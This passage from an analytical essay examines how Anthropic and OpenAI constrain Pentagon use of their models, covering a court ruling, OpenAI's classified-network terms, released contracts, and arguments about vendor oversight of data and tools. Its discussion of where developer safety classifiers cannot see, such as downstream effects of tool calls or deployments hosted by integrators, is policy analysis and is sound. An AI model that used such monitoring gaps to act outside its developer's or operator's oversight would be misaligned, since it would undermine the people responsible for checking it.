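Henderson warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. If she is right, a developer that enforces its contract with a working filter may increase its legal exposure. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, and the court still upheld its exclusion.

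On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Nobody had reported a decision by early December. For now, Lin's ruling blocks one designation, and the other remains in effect.

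### OpenAI's five levers

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified deployments, including Anthropic's.

| Lever | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's description of its agreement |
|---|---|---|
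| Contract terms | Two banned uses | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions |
| Training | Models tailored to national security users | No models without safety training |
| Filters | Risk scores that Anthropic could not see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Hosting | Model supplied to the Pentagon or a prime contractor | Cloud only, with no models on devices in the field |
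| Cleared staff | Responded to feedback from the Pentagon's tests | Engineers working with the government, and safety researchers "in the loop" |

OpenAI's contract terms are narrower than its announced principles. The company says that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it published forbids this only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every engagement, so the clause may leave some autonomous weapons outside the ban. OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy will not loosen its terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. However, the sentence on human control in the published extract has no date, although the sentence on testing cites the directive by its 2023 date.

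The surveillance clause comes closest to regulating data. OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on 2 March that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. This limits how the Pentagon may use such data but does not forbid connecting it to a model. The clause seems to allow the convoy planner, running an exercise in Texas, to have her assistant search purchased phone-location records to estimate traffic, but it probably bars anyone from asking the same assistant where a particular driver slept last night. OpenAI would have to see the queries to tell the two uses apart.

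The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This restricts who can use the model, but it would not obviously stop a combatant command from giving the model a report that one of those agencies had written.

Cloud-only hosting rules out running a model aboard a drone. OpenAI concludes that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which it says would require a model on the device. That conclusion is too strong if a model in the cloud can call a tool that sends instructions to a weapon. The link might be slow or unreliable, and the platform might not offer such a tool, but whoever configures the platform decides whether it does. A cloud-hosted model could submit a movement order for the convoy as easily as one on a laptop.

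OpenAI's claim to control its safety systems is the more substantial one. If its classifiers read the model's full input and output, they would receive the tool descriptions, the retrieved threat reports and each tool call, and could block a call to a strike tool even though the platform permitted it. They could not detect what a call triggers in other systems. For example, a classifier would treat "Mark route closed" as harmless if it had no information about the automation that cancels convoys when a route is closed.

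The public description also leaves out who can read the classifiers' results on a secret network and whether the classifiers run when a user reaches an OpenAI model through MSS. They may not run if Palantir hosts the model.

Michael's memo accused Anthropic of being able to interfere with Claude during operations, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers on a live system, which is much closer to the power Michael feared. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI's terms, though it may have conditions on updates that are not public.

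OpenAI's cleared staff could matter most for data and tools, because they might see a builder connecting something unsafe. Being "in the loop" does not by itself give them authority to stop it. The one formal remedy OpenAI mentions is ending the contract if the government violates it, which is a drastic response to one badly configured assistant.

### The released contracts

In September 2026, the news site The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents, which it obtained through a lawsuit. The documents include the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to automated decision-making.

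The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a close exchange of information under these contracts. The companies may receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they advise the CDAO on strategy, report on what their models can do and forecast the risks of future ones. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use.

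These terms could help a developer understand how the military uses its model. For instance, OpenAI could use a realistic set of threat reports to test whether its model notices the culvert. But a test dataset is only a sample, and the platform may later connect the model to very different sources.

The Intercept reports no clause that lets a developer approve data sources, limit an agent's tools or inspect an integrator's configuration. The government blacked out much of the text, including the descriptions of work added in later versions, so such a clause may still exist.

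The newest OpenAI document, dated 27 February, covers classified networks and has the most bearing on configuration. It allows OpenAI to place engineers with combatant commands and other military organisations to help government staff set up and use its system. This supports the company's claim about cleared staff. The document also contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. That section could give OpenAI a right to inspect deployments or give the Pentagon a right to inspect OpenAI.

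Another document in the release refers to OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and no current contract includes the phrase, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

Google and xAI also have agreements for classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for those documents. None of the papers it received on either company has an oversight section. That is weak evidence about their current terms, because OpenAI's oversight section is in its amendment for classified use. Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" wording in the Pentagon's AI contracts, so Google and xAI have probably accepted it. There is no public information on whether either company runs its own filters on classified networks or has staff who can see how the military configures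 its models.

### Are use limits empty?

One argument holds that a developer's use limits are worthless if it cannot see how the customer has configured the model:

1. Whether a use breaks a limit depends on what data the model reads and what its tool calls do.
2. The developer can see neither.
3. A limit that the developer cannot check does not restrain the customer.

OpenAI made a milder version of this argument when it criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies.

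The Texas exercise supports the first premise, since the same assistant could comply with or break the surveillance clause depending on the query. The second premise fits what Anthropic told the court. It also fits Amodei's answer to Bloomberg, cited by The Intercept, that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. That premise may be only partly true for OpenAI.

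The third premise is the weakest. Customers often keep promises that nobody can check. Pentagon lawyers read contracts, and an officer ordered to break one can object or tell an inspector general. The Pentagon also spent months trying to remove Anthropic's two bans, which suggests it expected them to have some effect. But it objected partly to the principle of a vendor setting limits, so its effort doesn't prove that the bans changed what anyone did.

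Use limits therefore have some effect even though they are unverified, but that effect depends on the customer's own compliance. A developer could improve on this without taking control of anything, for example by asking the customer to report when it gives a model a new kind of tool. The convoy planner's headquarters would then report that her assistant can now submit orders, and the developer could object before a breach rather than learn about it afterwards.

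### Should a vendor have any control?

Hegseth's case against Anthropic rests on a claim about who should make military decisions. It can be set out in three steps:

1. The choice of a military assistant's data and tools can change how an operation goes.
2. People who answer to the law and to an elected government should make such choices.
3. A private developer does not answer to the public in that way.

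So no developer should control the configuration. People who agree on little else accept much of this argument. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who criticizes the military's use of these models, told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over matters that are "ultimately state obligations".

The best objection is that refusing to sell something for a particular use is different from controlling an operation. A haulage firm that will not carry ammunition does not command the convoy, and the military can hire another firm, just as the Pentagon could replace Claude.

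The Pentagon can reply that few companies make the best models, and that a refusal during a war could leave it without a replacement. Its own deadline for removing Anthropic's products was 180 days. But Palantir's chief technology officer said that replacing Claude had no operational impact, which is hard to reconcile with this argument.

The argument also has awkward consequences for Palantir, a private company whose engineers help to configure MSS. Defenders of the argument would say that Palantir works under official direction and that officials can reverse its choices. That is a reasonable answer, but it would also allow a developer to see the configuration, warn about it and even help to write it, provided that an official made the final decision.

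The argument is strong against requiring a company to approve exceptions by telephone during an operation. It is much weaker against limits that both sides accepted in advance, and it gives hardly any reason to keep the developer uninformed.

### Can a developer vouch for the model?

The remaining argument is about safety claims, whoever controls the configuration:

1. How reliably a model performs depends on the data it receives and the tools it can call.
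2. A developer can test its model only with data and tools that it has or can imitate.
3. A classified deployment may use others that the developer has never seen.

A developer therefore cannot vouch for the model in that deployment. The convoy assistant illustrates the first premise, because its answer about the northern route depended on whether the search cut-off hid the culvert report. Testing the model alone would not reveal this dependence.

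One objection is that nobody needs the developer's assurance, just as nobody relies on an engine maker to certify the whole aircraft. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud providers already test each Claude model before use, with prompts that resemble real tasks. The information-sharing terms in the contracts could also make the developer's own tests more realistic.

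The conclusion still holds under this objection, but the job goes to someone else. Whoever does it has to know the tools and test again when they change. If a builder adds a "submit movement order" tool a month after the model passes its tests, those results no longer cover everything the assistant can do. The integrator is well placed to notice the change, but it has a commercial interest in the test results.

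Anthropic did not need to know the Pentagon's tools to warn that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, because failures in its own tests were reason enough for caution. But OpenAI says it is "confident" its models will not power autonomous weapons, and whether that holds depends on tools that other people can add. That assurance would be much more convincing if OpenAI's cleared staff saw every change to the tool list. The redacted oversight section may give them that right.
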